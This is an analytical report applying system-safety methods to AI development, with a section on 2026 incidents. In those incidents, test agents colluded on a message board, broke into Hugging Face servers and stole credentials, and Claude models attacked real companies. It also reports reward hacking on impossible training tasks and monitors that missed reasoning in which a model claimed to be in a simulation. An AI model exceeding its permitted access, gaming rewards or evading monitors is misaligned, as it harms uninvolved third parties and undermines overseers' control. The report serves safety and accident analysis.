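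### Evidence from disasters and interviews

Kroll and colleagues drew six lessons from studies of past disasters, which they call "unlearned" because they see the same conditions in AI development.

| Lesson | Cases | How it appears in AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | Challenger, Three Mile Island | Companies treat benchmark scores as safety |
| Incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Targets reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers have no veto |
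| Permanent rush | Chernobyl, the submarine USS Scorpion | Companies release quickly, and others soon depend on trial versions |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Findings about harm go through lawyers and public relations staff |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl, many computer security incidents | Companies leave safety to filters and guard models |
| Kick the can | Uber's Tempe crash, Air France flight 447, Chernobyl | A "human in the loop" takes on the liability |

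Chernobyl appears under three of the six lessons, so they overlap. The fifth lesson is the general claim behind the test, and the others describe ways an organization can get into that position.

Kroll and colleagues chose cases in which earlier research had found each condition. They write that these conditions are common in the information technology sector. If so, most companies with these conditions have not had a disaster, and finding all six in one company would not show that it was about to have one. The lessons are more useful as a list of places to look for hazards than as a way to predict disasters.

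*Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 12 professionals at ten Dutch government organizations. Half worked for bodies that use machine learning and half for agencies that supervise its use. The researchers asked broadly about risks and ways to reduce them, then sorted 328 passages from the transcripts and arrived at five categories of risk factor: organizational complexity, an underdeveloped safety culture, lack of knowledge, poor data and algorithm quality, and system complexity.

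The interviewees disagreed about how much the technology itself matters. One did not think things often go wrong in the technical details, but most named biased data or poor model performance as a risk. One described an algorithm that an organization used despite its very low accuracy. That hazard would probably disappear if the model met a reasonable specification.

The study reports what people perceive, not how often accidents happen. Its initial codes came from Leveson's concepts, which made the answers more likely to fit her theory. Dobbe and Wolters (2024), in *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, used a similar method in finance, taking eight dimensions of vulnerability from the literature and checking them through interviews about two real applications. Both studies are better evidence that these problems occur than that the theory behind the categories is right.

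### Requirements and warnings that arrive late

Two teams can each keep to their schedule and still leave no time for the work that connects them. In one of the PHASE loss scenarios, a responsible AI analyst lacks time to review a dataset and set safety requirements before the product has to launch. Suppose a proper review takes three weeks, and the data team finishes on its agreed date, two weeks before the launch. The analyst works at the expected speed and the product manager launches on time, but nobody has set the requirements. The late filtering requirements for the image generator can arise in the same way.

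The scenario is a reconstruction, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Kroll and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from an empirical study of US AI companies. The companies' involvement of outside stakeholders overwhelmingly began late in development, when changes are presumably harder to make.

Safeguards can also lag behind releases. At a hypothetical company, the model team releases a new version every 6 weeks. The safeguards team needs 14 weeks to get from an observed problem to a working safeguard: 2 to confirm the problem, 4 to collect examples, 5 to train a filter and 3 to test it.

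| Week | Model team | Safeguards team |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Releases version 1 | Receives a report of a problem in version 1 |
| 6 | Releases version 2 | Finishes collecting examples from version 1 |
| 12 | Releases version 3 | Is testing the filter on version 1 |
| 14 | Is preparing version 4 | Puts the filter into use |

If releases are six weeks apart and a safeguard arrives 14 weeks after somebody observes a problem, two or three newer versions are out by then, and the team built the safeguard for none of them. The number is two for problems observed in the first four weeks after a release and three for problems observed in the last two weeks before the next.

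Both teams have met their targets, so the hazard appears only at the level of the organization. Even if the safeguards team cut its time from 14 weeks to 10, two newer versions would still be out by the time it finished whenever the problem was found more than two weeks after a release. The team would need to take less than 6 weeks to have any chance of finishing before the next version.

The company lacks a rule that connects the two schedules. For example, it could forbid the release of a version until the safeguards team has tested the existing filters on it and somebody has checked it for every open problem. This would delay some releases, and the model team would have good reason to object if the versions barely differed, since a filter built for version 1 might still work well on version 3.

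Developing a model is more dangerous if each version can do things the last one could not. Rismani and colleagues describe loss scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the safeguards, and they consider this class of scenario unique to AI. Leveson's book has a section on controls that weaken over time, but in these scenarios the controls can stay the same while the model becomes more capable.

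### Feedback that reaches nobody with authority

A warning can also arrive on time but reach people who can't act on it or aren't obliged to. The image demo's product team never saw what the output filter blocked, and the testers' unease about GPT-4o was given little weight because the numbers were favorable.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 is the best-known example. Kroll and colleagues recount that a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching below the temperature range for which the rockets had been designed. Pressure at both NASA and its contractor kept these warnings from stopping the launch. The rubber seals failed in cold outside their specified conditions, so it is doubtful that even they violated their specification. The engineers did their job by warning, and the managers may have done theirs too, if it was to weigh such warnings against the schedule rather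 than to follow them.

Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department then changed core assumptions in its risk model. In control terms, it adjusted the sensor when the bank should have acted on the reading. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

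Some organizations discourage people from giving warnings. Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, testified that the company systematically ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls. In the Dutch study, a data scientist said that the people who try hardest to be transparent get punished the most. The data scientist knew of a mistake whose political consequences still made open development difficult four years later.

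Companies sometimes respond by appointing an official critic. Kroll and colleagues point to experiments in which a devil's advocate had limited effect when the other participants knew the dissent was only part of the procedure. They argue that allowing people to raise a concern does not prevent the outcome. It matters more whether the organization has agreed beforehand to treat that kind of concern as decisive, so nobody has to win the argument again each time.

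Large internet companies already do this for reliability, through a practice called site reliability engineering. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept, and they postpone new features once a service has used up this "error budget". For example, a service that must be available 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Managers can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review.

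A similar budget for harmful outputs would give safety staff more authority, but a company might be less willing to keep to it. An outage costs the company money at once, while a harmful answer may mostly hurt other people. Kroll and colleagues therefore expect that regulation or outside pressure will sometimes be needed to hold companies to the budget.

### Responsibilities with gaps and overlaps

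A manager at one of the Dutch supervisory agencies named overlapping responsibility as a hazard. When two people are responsible for the same thing, each may assume that "it will probably be all right" because the other is also responsible.

Suppose one reviewer, working alone, catches 90% of the serious problems in a dataset. Two equally careful reviewers who make independent mistakes would together miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). But if each relies on the other and catches only 60%, they miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4), which is worse than the single reviewer's 10%. The pair does worse than the single reviewer if each catches less than about 68%. If their jobs are defined only as "review the dataset", both reviewers can fulfill their duties while together missing more problems than one would alone.

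Overlap can also produce contradictory instructions. Kroll and colleagues mention a mid-air collision in which the central issue was whether pilots had to follow an automatic collision warning system or a person could overrule it. Each source can work as designed, but the hazard remains until a rule establishes which one takes priority.

Gaps are likely where a task passes from one organization to another. Several Dutch interviewees said that responsibilities become less clear when a private company helps design a system. One noted that much of the knowledge about a system comes from temporary consultants and leaves with them. Another said that whoever is responsible should have the chance to prevent accidents, but that a minister with no affinity for data science does not always have that chance.

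"Kick the can", the last of the six lessons, often conceals such a gap. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a drug the patient should not take. The nurse who checks the chatbot's answers gets the blame for missing the mistake. But the chatbot may have stayed within its permitted error rate, and the nurse may have checked each answer as instructed without knowing where the chatbot tends to go wrong. Nobody was responsible for making sure that a nurse could catch these mistakes. People also tend to be poor backups for automation, because they become complacent and lose track of the situation when they aren't in active control.

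Delfos and colleagues recommend a gap analysis, which Leveson's book also covers. The analyst lists the controls that safety requires and looks for any that the organization lacks. The control diagram makes this fairly easy if people describe their duties honestly and the analyst asks about the work between teams.

### Teams that believe different things about the same system

In one case from the Dutch interviews, public bodies kept making wrong decisions that harmed a citizen. When everyone involved finally met, they discovered that the organization receiving certain data interpreted it differently from the organization that had issued it.

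This is probably the clearest published example of a hazard that passes the test. The issuing organization could have recorded the data correctly by its own definition, and the receiving organization could have applied its rules correctly to what it thought the data meant. Better software at either one would have led to the same wrong decisions, because the remedy was for somebody to compare the two definitions.

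The developers of a medical alarm and the physician who uses it can make different assumptions about what it means. Rismani and colleagues note that an audit could find a sepsis model's accuracy or fairness acceptable, and a physician could still trust an imperfect alarm too much or misread it. Suppose the developers set the alarm to sound early, knowing that two in three alarms would be false. That may be sensible if they expect the physician to respond by ordering a test. But a physician who believes that nearly every alarm is correct may start treatment immediately and stop looking for other illnesses.

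The Boeing 737 MAX accidents fit this pattern less well. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. The version in the new aircraft differed in important ways, but nobody told the pilots, so the parties held different beliefs about the same equipment. But Kroll and colleagues also report that business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety activities, so a misunderstanding between people who were all doing their jobs does not fully explain the accidents.

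An STPA team can look for such conflicts by writing down what each controller believes and comparing them. In an AI company, it could ask the training team and the release team what a benchmark score means, or ask two teams to define "harmful" separately. This takes little time compared with most model tests, but it reveals only the differences the STPA team thinks to ask about.

### Controls that weaken under pressure

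A control structure that is adequate when a company designs it can become inadequate without anyone deciding that it should. When a project falls behind, people often make up the time by reducing safety margins. During the Cold War, for example, the US Navy shortened a planned overhaul of the submarine Scorpion and left out safety-critical work to return it to service sooner, and the submarine was later lost.

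At Chernobyl, a planned safety test started many hours late because nearby factories needed power to meet their end-of-quarter quotas. By then the reactor was in a hazardous condition that the late shift did not recognize. Kroll and colleagues see similar pressure in talk of an "AI race" and in release cycles that leave hardly any time for a product to stabilize.

This kind of hazard is hard to spot with the test because the specifications change. Someone who uses a manager-approved exception to a safety rule is still complying with the rules. After many exceptions, everyone may still be meeting their specifications even though those specifications no longer prevent the hazard. An analyst has to compare the current specifications with the original ones, or with what is needed to prevent the hazard.

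Success also weakens controls. One Dutch interviewee described the attitude as "It has been working for years, so why should I criticize?" Yet in their interviews, Delfos and colleagues did not find the idea that systems tend to migrate toward higher risk. Three other important ideas from system safety were also missing: explicit safety goals and constraints, the inclusion of systemic factors in a system's design, and the development of safety control structures. The researchers had not asked about these ideas directly, so their absence is only mild evidence that the organizations neglect them. But gradual drift is hard to see from inside, and people may well not mention it unless asked.

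### NASA's Independent Technical Authority

The fullest earlier analysis of an organization by these methods concerns a reform at NASA. After losing the shuttle Columbia in 2003, the agency set up an Independent Technical Authority to improve safety decisions. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) examined how this reform could go wrong.

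The analysts identified one hazard, poor engineering and management decisions that lead to an accident, and derived four requirements from it. Safety had to come first in technical decisions. Highly qualified experts had to make those decisions, with wide participation by the workforce. The decisions had to be credible and based on available safety analyses. People also needed a way to express technical concerns and have conflicts resolved.

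The team then drew NASA's safety control structure and traced each requirement to the people responsible for it. This revealed some omissions, as well as overlapping responsibilities that could lead to conflict. For the hazard analysis, they adapted the idea of unsafe control actions to an organization that makes decisions:

- The authority makes or approves an unsafe decision.
- It disallows a safe one.
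- It takes too long to decide.
- It decides well, but the decision has too little effect on the system's design, construction or operation.

A team looked for risks in every part of NASA involved in safety decisions and found 250. Most seemed important, but nobody could monitor them all at once, so the team sorted them into immediate concerns, longer-term concerns and risks that standard processes could handle.

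To set priorities, the team also simulated how the organization would change over time. The simulation had nine connected parts, including the launch rate, the allocation of resources to safety, the skills of safety staff, learning from incidents, and the authority itself. About 75% of the 250 risks corresponded to variables in the simulation.

The researchers ran the simulation 200 times, randomly varying the assumptions about the authority by up to 30% in either direction. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, though complacency slowly reduced its effectiveness. In the others, it gained influence quickly and then collapsed because it lacked resources, support or staff. Accidents followed, and NASA put more money into safety, but the authority had by then lost too much credibility to use the money well. Overloaded staff issued large numbers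 of waivers so that the shuttles could keep flying.

Waivers are a good sign of danger, but in the simulation they accumulated only once risk was already rising fast. The number of problems under investigation rose earlier. At first, staff responded by investigating faster, but as the load grew they cut corners, their fixes became less effective, and the backlog grew further. Another promising early sign was whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, because people inside an organization notice which jobs carry prestige.

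Carlucci and colleagues recommend that AI companies track exceptions to their safety rules, but a company that does this might learn of problems rather late. It could also count unresolved incidents and monitor who applies to join the safety team and who leaves it.

The analysis also found a hazard that clearly appears only at the level of the organization. NASA protected the authority's senior experts, called technical warrant holders, from schedule and budget pressure by giving them separate managers and budgets. But they depended on "trusted agents", who worked for both them and the shuttle projects. Even if every agent did both jobs as described, the independent experts would still be basing decisions on information from people the projects could pressure. A safety committee at an AI company would be in the same position if product engineers prepared its evidence.

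The simulation's numbers deserve less confidence than this finding about structure. The researchers based the model of the authority on NASA's implementation plan and their own experience of the agency. The share of successful runs depends on their starting assumptions and how far they varied them, so a 75% share does not mean the reform had a 75% chance of success. The simulation is about how one change leads to another, and its dates mean little. In a successful run, a serious accident occurs around month 850, more than 70 years after the start. Dulac and colleagues call for more work to evaluate the indicators on the real system.

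They also start from the hypothesis that safety culture can be "modeled, formally analyzed, and engineered". Kroll and colleagues endorse a nearly opposite warning from the sociologist Susan Silbey, that engineers wrongly treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. The NASA study supports a weaker version of the hypothesis. Managers can change who reports to whom and who pays for the safety analysis. The budget and authority they give a safety job will also affect whether people regard it as prestigious, though managers cannot order them to.

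### Would a test of the model catch these hazards anyway?

A defender of model testing could reply that organizational hazards matter only if they make the model worse, and that a good test would detect the effect. If requirements arrive too late to keep harmful images out of the training data, the model will probably produce harmful images, and testers can look for them. On this view, the developer needs better tests more than it needs diagrams of its organization.

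The usual answer is that a model test may catch a fault but not its cause, which will then produce another fault. Suppose testers find that a model misunderstands a dialect, and the company retrains it with more examples of that dialect. If the analyst still has no time to review datasets, the next dataset may have a different fault, and there may be no test for it.

This answer is fairly weak for late requirements. If the developer knows which faults to expect, tests for them before every release, and blocks any model that fails, the delay mostly just adds the expense of redoing work. The invented company could handle its late safeguards this way, by checking each new version for every problem still open. The answer is also weak for gaps in responsibility that leave a measurable fault in the model, such as when nobody remembered to collect a category of data. Adding a test may then be cheaper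 and quicker than reorganizing the teams.

The case for treating a hazard as organizational is much stronger when the hazard comes from conflicting beliefs. Testing either Dutch organization's software would not have revealed the misread data if the testers shared their own organization's definition. The harm appeared in decisions about a citizen, and each part of the process looked correct to the people in charge of it.

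Adding tests is also of little use when nobody has to act on the results. Pressure that weakens other controls can weaken the tests too. A developer could cut its evaluations from four weeks to one, drop the tests that take longest, and report that its models pass every test both before and after the change.

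## Intrusions by AI agents in 2026, traced back through the organizations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. The accident happened during development, while OpenAI was measuring what its models could do. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. Two long accounts provide some of the information needed to analyze the accident with CAST, the STAMP method for explaining accidents.

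On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed timeline. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which reconstructs what the agents did from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research and spent six days at OpenAI. Neither account is organized around CAST's questions, so using them to answer those questions requires interpretation.

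### The loss and the broken constraints

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve secret data, called the flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing such work, because it wanted to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with each other.

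Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data, so the loss fell mainly on Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

Two safety constraints had failed. The first was that agents without safeguards must not act on computers outside the test. The second was that if they do, somebody must find out quickly and stop them.

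Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents met on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Within hours of meeting, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read a research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. The investigators understand that OpenAI had not included this check, so the flags alone would have earned a perfect score. In control terms, the agents had a wrong process model of their grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked.

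OpenAI describes the motive more simply, as a search for solutions online. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because agents often expressed both interests. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. AI agents classified these interests, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail.

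### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

OpenAI's timeline contains five occasions on which staff received a relevant signal.

| Date | Signal | Who received it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents use a message board and reach the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI describes none |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detects agents scanning the internal network | On-call responders, who trace the scan to ExploitGym and find the message board | They advise that the evaluation need not stop |
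| July 5 | Agents have overloaded the service that supplies software packages | Incident responders, who find that an intruder had administrator control of it | They take it offline and rebuild it with tighter restrictions; evaluations resume on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent | OpenAI | The next day, as a customer, it asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
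| July 19 | A monitoring tool detects unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Incident responders | They begin stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours later |

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. Missing a sign requires a different fix from failing to act on one.

The feedback worked on June 27, when the tool raised an alert and the responders correctly identified both the evaluation and the message board. They then decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that ExploitGym tells agents to attack software, so a responder would expect activity that looks like an attack, and this scan had stayed inside the research environment. OpenAI is only now developing rules on how severe a signal must be before staff escalate it. The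 responders may therefore have done their job as OpenAI had defined it, which would make this an organizational-level hazard.

The response on July 5 was much stronger and would have been sensible for an ordinary break-in. Staff closed the vulnerable paths, revoked the agents' credentials and told the software's developer about the flaw. But these steps repaired the service and left the agents with the same tasks and the same reasons to look for another way out. Agents reached the internet again within a day of the restart.

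OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Its on-call staff had found the board eight days earlier, but the people deciding whether to restart the evaluations apparently did not know about it.

At the time of the May warning, OpenAI was still training the research prototype that later led the attack, and agents could use the message board and reach the internet during that training. When the company reviewed one of the prototype's training runs afterwards, it found that serious cases of unauthorized communication between agents had risen sharply during the run. A faster response in May might therefore have changed the model as well as the environment.

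Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. This is true of July 8 to July 19, when staff received no alert that agents were attacking another company. OpenAI had been monitoring models' written reasoning mostly where its own staff used coding agents, and much less in research. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, which is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the alert would have helped only if the responders had decided differently than on June 27.

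### Two companies with half the evidence each

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, but its staff knew of no reason to search them for Hugging Face. OpenAI's question on July 17 shows that, in its process model at that point, it was possibly one of the victims.

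On July 20, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and OpenAI's server name appeared in Hugging Face's own investigation. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

OpenAI did nothing to end the attack. Many agents' runs stopped on July 12 for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face, the victim, cut off the rest on July 13. OpenAI was running the test and should have issued that control action.

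Even the discovery depended partly on luck. The alert on July 19 came from a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, they would not have triggered that alert. After the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, before the first attempt to stop the evaluation.

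### Anthropic and its outside evaluator

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In a later assessment, it added a fourth, from January 2026, which it had found in August while preparing transcripts for METR. Anthropic's first search had missed some relevant records. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

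Unlike in OpenAI's incidents, each run involved a single agent, and no agent tried to hide what it was doing. The models also did not have to escape, because a mistake in the setup had left the test connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

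The same outside partner had built all four tests. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, which was false because of the partner's mistake. None of the prompts listed the systems Claude was allowed to attack.

It is less clear who was responsible for checking the boundary between the test and the live internet. The partner built the environment, and Anthropic supplied models without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on the environment's configuration as its one layer of defense, and that it had needed a process to verify that a test was sealed. The misconfiguration was an ordinary component failure, but the missing check was an organizational failure, because each side could have assumed that the other had done it.

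In the same post, Anthropic maintains that its internal security was not a contributing factor. This is true only in the narrow sense that no model broke out of Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic also writes that its monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". A CAST analysis would count both the decision to run unprotected models in someone else's environment and the lack of monitoring there as contributing factors.

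Feedback was also much slower at Anthropic than at OpenAI. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had already criticized the slow detection when the earliest known incident was from April. According to the letter, Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and nothing in its answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the problem.

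Meta and Google also disclosed intrusions, on August 5 and in September, and attributed them at least partly to misconfigured tests. Both had used the outside evaluator Irregular. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described an incident involving Irregular as separate from its own. If several developers depend on one evaluator, a mistake in its standard setup can affect all of them, but each developer sees only its own transcripts. A contract requiring the evaluator to report a fault to every client would give developers the missing feedback.

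A sealed boundary would not have prevented every case. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. When a test needs the internet, someone has to watch what the model does and be able to stop it.

### Pauses and repairs

Both companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym by July 20, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research prototype and the models derived from it. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that it later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and suspended its riskier reinforcement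 learning for several weeks.

A pause prevents harm only while it lasts, so the conditions for restarting matter more than its length. OpenAI had already paused cyber evaluations in early July and restarted them after fixing the flaws it knew about. The table groups the main changes since then by what they alter.

| What changes | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The model | More training on safe behavior for agents; rewards that discourage misaligned actions | Removal or repair of training tasks that reward cheating; more alignment training |
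| A control action | No internet access for high-risk work beyond a controlled cache; tools to halt an evaluation across the company | Automatic blocking of escape attempts; prompts that state which targets and actions are allowed |
| A feedback channel | Monitoring of reasoning and actions in training and evaluation; regular automated attacks on its own defenses | Alerts to a person when a model tries to escape; a check of the test's isolation before each evaluation |
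| The division of responsibility | Named teams for each kind of incident; clearer authority to pause work | Required practices for outside evaluators with access to unprotected models |

Most of the detail is in the two middle rows, which is understandable because a company can install a firewall or a monitor faster than it can reorganize its staff or retrain a model. But the decision on June 27 falls in the last row, where OpenAI mostly describes plans. It says it will identify which teams must respond, and it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signals.

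Anthropic's automated monitors flag training tasks that a model could cheat on. Here too, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

New monitors also have limits. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught its three main incidents. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior, but those that review written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model wrote that it was in a simulation and the monitor also treated this as true. OpenAI's repairs rely heavily on reading models' reasoning, though OpenAI also monitors their actions.

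One of Anthropic's changes asks evaluators to confirm that every task has a solution, which takes little effort and addresses a likely cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which (22%) no model has ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The benchmark's developers had warned that many of the tasks might be impossible, so OpenAI could have removed the doubtful ones, though this might also have removed some that a better model could solve.

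### Were the models themselves the main cause?

On a rival reading, the companies' procedures mattered less than the models' dispositions. The models were willing to attack uninvolved people to pass a test, and a model with better dispositions would not have broken in even when it could.

The transcripts strongly support this reading, as they show that the models could recognize a limit but rarely acted on it. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One noted this, added "However task impossible, peers doing it", and continued. The investigators searched all their transcripts for agents that considered telling a human and found three to six, none of which did so. A few agents showed restraint. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it regarded this as social engineering.

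Anthropic has moved toward this reading. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, and its behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Since all three took the same test, the difference must come from the models.

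OpenAI made the opposite comparison by changing a model's surroundings. When given the software and instructions that customers get, the model compromised infrastructure outside its task less than 1% as often as before. Opus 4.7 also attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. These results favor the control reading because a few lines of instruction made a large difference.

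The two comparisons don't show which factor matters more, because they involve different models and different tests, and OpenAI calls its result preliminary. They are consistent with the view that each accident required both a model that would attempt the intrusion and an inadequate boundary. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, and also that Claude should behave well when other defenses fail.

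In the Hugging Face case, the agents' dispositions better explain why they used the opening, while the control structure better explains why they had weeks to find it and why the victim had to stop them.

The companies' decisions also helped produce the dispositions. OpenAI found that some training tasks were impossible to complete as intended, often because a tool was broken or missing, and that models earned rewards for getting around the obstacle. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no setting for this. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received its reward. This kind of behavior became more common during at least one of the prototype's training runs.

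Anthropic tested the link directly by training a model on 80 real tasks known to allow cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems, while the same model before that training did nothing comparable. Such tasks get into training partly because of workload. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze all changes for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use.

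That explanation is incomplete. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and the bias did not increase during reinforcement learning. A better checking process might therefore not have prevented the bias.

### What outsiders still cannot check

A CAST analyst would next interview the on-call staff about June 27 and ask who approved the restart on July 7 and what that person had heard about the message board. OpenAI's report doesn't answer these questions. It also omits the exact prompt, as Forlini points out. The independent investigators only summarize the instructions, which were that agents should use the specified flaw and that other approaches would fail.

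The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards, its response and how the behavior arose in training. OpenAI could also remove confidential material, although the investigators state that they disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. They add that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting decisions. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts.

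The research prototype accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. The prototype may have been far more willing to attack, or OpenAI may simply have run many more copies of it. The investigators put the total number of agents at no fewer than tens of thousands, but they do not give a breakdown by model, which would help show whether the models' dispositions differed.

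METR has argued that a full investigation should also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior and whether the planned repairs address the root causes. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. OpenAI's account was partial, though Platformer notes that the company was not required to publish as much detail as it did. Anthropic has agreed to a broader inquiry by METR, initially for eight weeks, in which employees may share confidential information and METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

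## How well the analysis works

A hazard analysis is worth doing if it finds dangers that people would otherwise have missed, early enough to act on them. In machine learning, most published evidence comes from researchers who tried the methods on a few systems and described what they found.

### Forty-seven of each

Rismani and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same image generator. They found 47 failure modes with FMEA and 47 unsafe control actions with STPA.

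| Scope | FMEA | STPA | Example from FMEA | Example from STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 22 | 22 | A filter removes too few sensitive records | Filtering requirements reach the product team too late |
| Public demo | 14 | 16 | The model takes a long time to generate an image | New filters are not ready for the release |
| A filmmaker's use | 11 | 9 | The artist cannot enter prompts in their native language | The client states the requirements late |
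| Total | 47 | 47 | | |

The equal totals are a coincidence and don't show which method is better, because the length of each list depends on how finely the analyst divides the problems. PHASE's COMPAS example lists the judge misusing the prediction and the judge misusing the system as separate hazards, which a stricter analyst would probably have merged. It also uses one piece of missing feedback, about the quality of the data the judge enters, to explain two different unsafe actions.

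The methods differed mainly in the kinds of problems they drew attention to. STPA found more problems between teams, such as late requirements and missing feedback. FMEA covered in more depth how a single step could fail. For example, the prompt filter might catch inappropriate English words but miss Arabic ones written in Latin letters. FMEA also gave each failure a score, while STPA did not rank its 47 unsafe actions.

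Part of this difference came from how the researchers set up the FMEA. They described the filmmaker's work in seven steps but analyzed only the middle three: entering prompts, generating images and selecting them. They left out the step in which the filmmaker shares the storyboard with the client, although their STPA included the client. Similarly, the data-processing FMEA had a step for each of the six filters but none for communication between teams.

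The FMEA came close to one of STPA's main findings when it listed "No requirement to filter data for sensitive data" as the cause of a missing filter. STPA went further because it treats setting the requirement as a control action, so the analyst has to ask who sets it and what happens if it comes late. An FMEA team could ask the same questions if it added "send the requirements" to its list of steps, but STPA prompts the analyst to look at such communication.

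Rismani and colleagues suggest using both FMEA and STPA. The group that prepares the data could do an FMEA of its own work, while people with a wider view of the product do the STPA. The STPA would start earlier, because relations between parts of a system are often harder to change than a single step.

### What the study did not measure

One lead analyst did all six analyses, with feedback from three co-authors, so an idea from one method could easily have influenced the other. That may be why the concern about new English words appears under both methods. The developers did not take part in the analysis. If they had, they might have rejected some entries as impossible at their company and added others that an outsider would not think of.

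The researchers checked their results against published literature. This can show that other people have noticed a problem, but it is a poor test of STPA's most distinctive findings. A late requirement may be missing from the literature because it is new, because it is imaginary, or because every company that has the problem keeps it confidential, as companies usually do with internal problems.

Nobody compared the lists with later accidents either, so the study does not estimate how many of the 94 entries describe something that happens, or how many real hazards are missing. The researchers acknowledge that predictions of failures that have not yet occurred are hard to validate.

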